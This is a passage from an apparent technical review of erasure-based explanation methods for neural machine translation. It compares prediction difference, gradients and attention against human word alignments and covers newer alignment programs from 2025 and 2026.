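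Li and colleagues conclude that translation networks align words less well than fast-align because of target-driven words. This is nearly right for Chinese, where prediction difference is only two points behind fast-align on source-driven words. For German the gap on those words is still 11 points, so there must be another reason as well.

Fast-align does not use the network, yet it also does much worse on the target-driven words, so some of the difficulty must come from the words themselves. Many are probably function words, such as articles and prepositions, which often have no clear counterpart in the other language.

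One of the paper's examples is the translation "Zheng he is a world famous navigator". Chinese has no article here, so "a" should have no link, but the method has to link every target word to something, so it linked "a" to the Chinese word for "navigator". When Li and colleagues also allowed earlier target words as candidates, the method linked "a" to "is". The Chinese character for "he" usually means "and", and an older statistical system translated it that way. The network had already produced the surname "Zheng", and erasing target words showed that it used the surname to recognise "he" as a given name.

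Target-driven words pose the same redundancy problem that makes leave-one-out miss "awful" in a review that also contains "terrible". If the translation so far makes the next word almost certain, erasing its source word has little effect, even if the network would have relied on the source word without the earlier translated words.

### Attention as a way to admit less of the source

Ferrando and Costa-jussà found the same division with a different method. The structure of the decoder explains why attention so often goes to the almost empty vector of the end-of-sentence marker or the final full stop. At each step, the decoder adds the result of its attention over the source to a vector that represents the translation so far. Attention weights always add up to one, so the decoder cannot attend to nothing, but attending to an almost empty vector has nearly the same effect.

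They trained the network five times from different random starting weights. In one run, the final full stop served this role instead of the end-of-sentence marker.

To check the interpretation, Ferrando and Costa-jussà added slight noise first to all the source embeddings and then to the embeddings of the earlier target words, and measured how much the probability of a target word varied in each case. In "ladies and gentlemen", the probability of "gentlemen" varied strongly with noise in the earlier target words, and gradients indicated that "ladies" was the influential one. For words that depended strongly on the earlier target words, attention also tended to fall on the empty tokens.

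The share of words with more than half of their attention on these tokens was 49.1% for prepositions, 33.9% for particles, 12.4% for verbs and 6.8% for numerals. It was 24% for nouns but only 9.4% for articles and other determiners, so the difference is not simply one between function words and content words. Splitting words into pieces may partly explain this. The network split the name "Burtone" into three tokens, and after writing the first, it could partly predict the other two.

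Ignoring the empty tokens and linking each word to the source word with the next-highest weight lowered the AER from 47.7 to 39.3. With attention from one step later, the same change lowered it from 29.8 to 23.5. This improves the alignment but may make it a worse explanation, because it removes the sign that the source contributed little.

### Wrong links and wrong translations

Li and colleagues also asked whether alignment errors correlate with translation errors. They measured translation errors in two ways. With the human translation fixed, they counted how often the network's first choice differed from the word in that translation. When the network translated for itself, they counted how many words of the human translation were missing from its output.

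| Error rate | Link right | Link wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, different first choice | 34.87% | 49.24% |
| German, different first choice | 24.63% | 35.64% |
| Chinese, word missing | 31.72% | 40.73% |
| German, word missing | 23.84% | 40.09% |

The 24.63% is a correction of the paper's printed 23.63%, which is lower than the rates for both groups of words that make up the total. Only 24.63% fits the difference the paper reports.

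The increase was larger for source-driven words. On Chinese, a wrong link raised the rate of different first choices by 18.57 points for source-driven words and by 11.13 points for target-driven ones. In one example, the human translation was "Basescu elected Romanian president, faces challenge of forming government". The network produced "Romanian president elected to form government", omitting "faces", which prediction difference had wrongly linked to the name Basescu.

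Li and colleagues take this as evidence that alignment errors lead to translation errors. The association is clear, but the cause could run the other way. A word that the network gives a low probability is unlikely to be its first choice, and it is also hard to align, because erasure can lower that probability only slightly. Comparing right and wrong links among words of equal probability would help separate the two explanations. Both measures also count a good synonym as an error.

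### Erasing several source words

Erasure can also score each source word's importance for the whole translation, as He, Tu and colleagues (2019) showed in *Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance*. They replaced one source word with zeros, translated the sentence again, and measured the fall in BLEU, a score for how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one. They compared this method with integrated gradients, summed over all the output words.

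As a test, they replaced the highest-ranked words with zeros and measured BLEU. Erasure did better when they replaced only one word, which is expected because the test then repeats the measurement used to compute the erasure scores. Integrated gradients did better when they replaced two or more words, probably because the effects of source words interact.

He and colleagues also looked for untranslated words, which a network has left out of its translation wholly or in part. Annotators found 553 of them in 500 sentences translated from Chinese. An untranslated word should have contributed little to the output, so He and colleagues flagged the words with the lowest scores. F1 combines the share of flagged words that were really untranslated with the share of untranslated words that the method found:

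| Method | Lowest 5% flagged | Lowest 10% | Lowest 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.058 | 0.077 | 0.119 |
| Erasure | 0.154 | 0.170 | 0.192 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.248 | 0.316 | 0.342 |

Gradients performed clearly better, though even they missed many of the words or produced many false positives. However, the comparison puts erasure at a disadvantage because BLEU is a crude measure for a single sentence. Erasing a word can change the translation without changing its BLEU score, for example when one wrong word replaces another, so a word that the network used can look unused. This version of erasure also requires a human translation. Prediction difference does not, because it can measure the probability of the network's own output, but He and colleagues did not test it.

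The gradients required much more computation than erasure. At 300 steps per output word, a 20-word translation takes about 6,000 gradient computations, while erasing each word of a 20-word source sentence takes 21 translations.

### Faulty explanation or fact about the model

When prediction difference and a human annotator disagree, the explanation may be wrong, or the network may have relied on a different word. The score is defined as the exact effect of replacing one source word with zeros. The explanation can still be wrong if the zeros disturb the network in other ways, or if redundancy hides a word that the network uses.

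Li, Liu and colleagues (2020) tried to measure this without human links in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation*. For every output word, they took the source word and the earlier target word that an explanation ranked highest. They then trained a new network to predict the translation network's choice from these two words alone. The new network's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty, is low if the two words are informative. A perplexity of 5 is equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice among five equally likely words.

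| Method | Chinese, perplexity | Chinese, AER | German, perplexity | German, AER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction difference | 7.7 | 32.7 | 5.4 | 34.1 |
| Absolute gradient | 16.5 | 49.3 | 15.1 | 48.1 |
| Attention | 27.3 | 42.1 | 17.0 | 48.7 |
| Gradient times input | 263.5 | 79.2 | 197.4 | 73.5 |

Prediction difference performed best on both measures. On Chinese, attention matched the human links better than the absolute gradient did, but the words it selected were less informative about the network's choices.

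The perplexity test also covers target words that have no human link. These made up 4.7% to 9.2% of the words in three test sets. For example, in a sentence about flight delays, the translator added "as a result of", which corresponds to nothing in the Chinese.

The test is less independent of alignment than it looks, because it rewards consistent word pairs. If an explanation always pairs "believe" with "glauben", the new network has an easy task, and prediction difference produced the fewest different pairs. The test also favours methods that have access to the output word when they select their evidence. Attention does not have this access, so its selection cannot give hints about the word. The comparison leaves out SmoothGrad, and gradient times input is known to do badly on Transformers without it. With smoothing, Ding and colleagues got an AER of 36.4 on German, which is close to the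 34.1 here but comes from a different network.

A method can align words well without explaining a particular translation. In *Leveraging Neural Machine Translation for Word Alignment*, Zouhar and Pylypenko (2021) erased source words by deleting them or by inserting an unknown-word token. They also gave the network a single source word without its sentence and recorded the probability of a single target word as its translation. This simpler method aligned words better than either kind of erasure, with an alignment error rate (AER) of about 0.31 on Czech and English, but it cannot explain a particular translation because it ignores the sentence. Erasure scores were still useful as one of several inputs to a small network that reached an AER of 0.14.

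The results suggest that much of the mismatch comes from the model and the test rather than from prediction difference. The method agreed fairly well with human alignments on words that the network had chosen itself and on words that it predicted mainly from the source. It did worst on words that depended on the translation so far, for which human alignments were a poor standard. This doesn't explain the 11-point gap between the method and fast-align on source-driven German words. Some of that gap may come from the zero vector, redundancy between source words, or human translations that the network found improbable.

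### Alignment programs in 2025 and 2026

Current alignment programs compare the internal vectors of the two sentences and do not use a translation network's output. Ebing, Goldschmied and Glavaš (2025) built *TransAlign* from the encoder of NLLB, a multilingual translation network. The encoder processes the source sentence and the translation separately. The program computes the dot product of every source vector with every target vector, converts these products into probabilities in both directions, and links two words if both probabilities exceed 0.001.

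Without any training on word links, TransAlign had an alignment error rate (AER) of 17.7 for English-German, 18.8 for English-Chinese and 6.8 for English-French. It had the lowest AER of three programs for four of eight language pairs, and for six of eight when very common words such as articles were left out. Ebing and colleagues mainly want to carry labels, such as those marking the names of people and places, from a translation back to the original text, which they describe as the main remaining use of word alignment. After training on word links made by people, TransAlign did this better than the two other alignment programs for 28 languages.

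OmniAlign (Yang and colleagues, August 2026) uses the same kind of comparison with a general multilingual encoder, trained on about nine million texts with machine translations and then on word links made by people. Its alignment error rate (AER) for Chinese-English was 8.5, compared with 38.1 for fast-align and 4.8 for BinaryAlign. But when Yang and colleagues joined five test samples into one, BinaryAlign's AER rose to 22.8, while OmniAlign's was 8.6. With 50 samples joined, about 1,850 tokens, OmniAlign still had an AER of 12.6.

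Alignment error depends a good deal on the encoder. *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints*, a paper from August 2026, compared vectors from three models on six language pairs. The average AER was 20.7 for LaBSE, an encoder trained to match sentences with their translations, and 29.5 for a Qwen model.

These programs would draw the same links if a person had written the translation, which is an advantage for some purposes. In *Which Tokens Need Context?*, Appicharla, Gain and colleagues (2026) used such a program on human translations to find which words depend on neighbouring sentences. When they put the previous sentence in front of the source sentence, pronouns in the source lost 11% to 13% of their links, far more than most other words. Part of this loss was an artefact of the program, since pronouns also lost links when the added sentence was random.

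Such links cannot replace erasure for explaining why a network chose a word, because erasure measures the effect on the network's own output. Researchers also now use erasure to test faster methods. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses a language model's attention weights to score parts of the model's input, then checks the scores by removing the highest-ranked parts and measuring how far the probability of the model's output falls.

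Nourbakhsh and colleagues gave a teacher network's saliency maps to a student network, and Value Zeroing, which erases tokens inside the network, did well in their experiment. With the larger teacher and translation from German to English, Value Zeroing maps raised the student's BLEU score from 26.1 to 51.4. Attention maps raised it to 39.0 and gradient times input to 28.2. The gains were this large partly because the maps were computed from the correct translation and the student also received them during testing, so they revealed some of the answer. Nourbakhsh and colleagues left out many other erasure methods because they would have taken too long to run on so much text.

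Erasing both source and target words could also help detect hallucinations, which are fluent translations that have little to do with the source. Ferrando and Costa-jussà describe hallucinations as an extreme case of the network depending on what it has already translated. An alignment program might find few links between a hallucination and its source, but it might also find few in a person's free translation. If erasing source words hardly changes the probabilities but erasing earlier target words changes them a lot, the network was probably continuing its own text.
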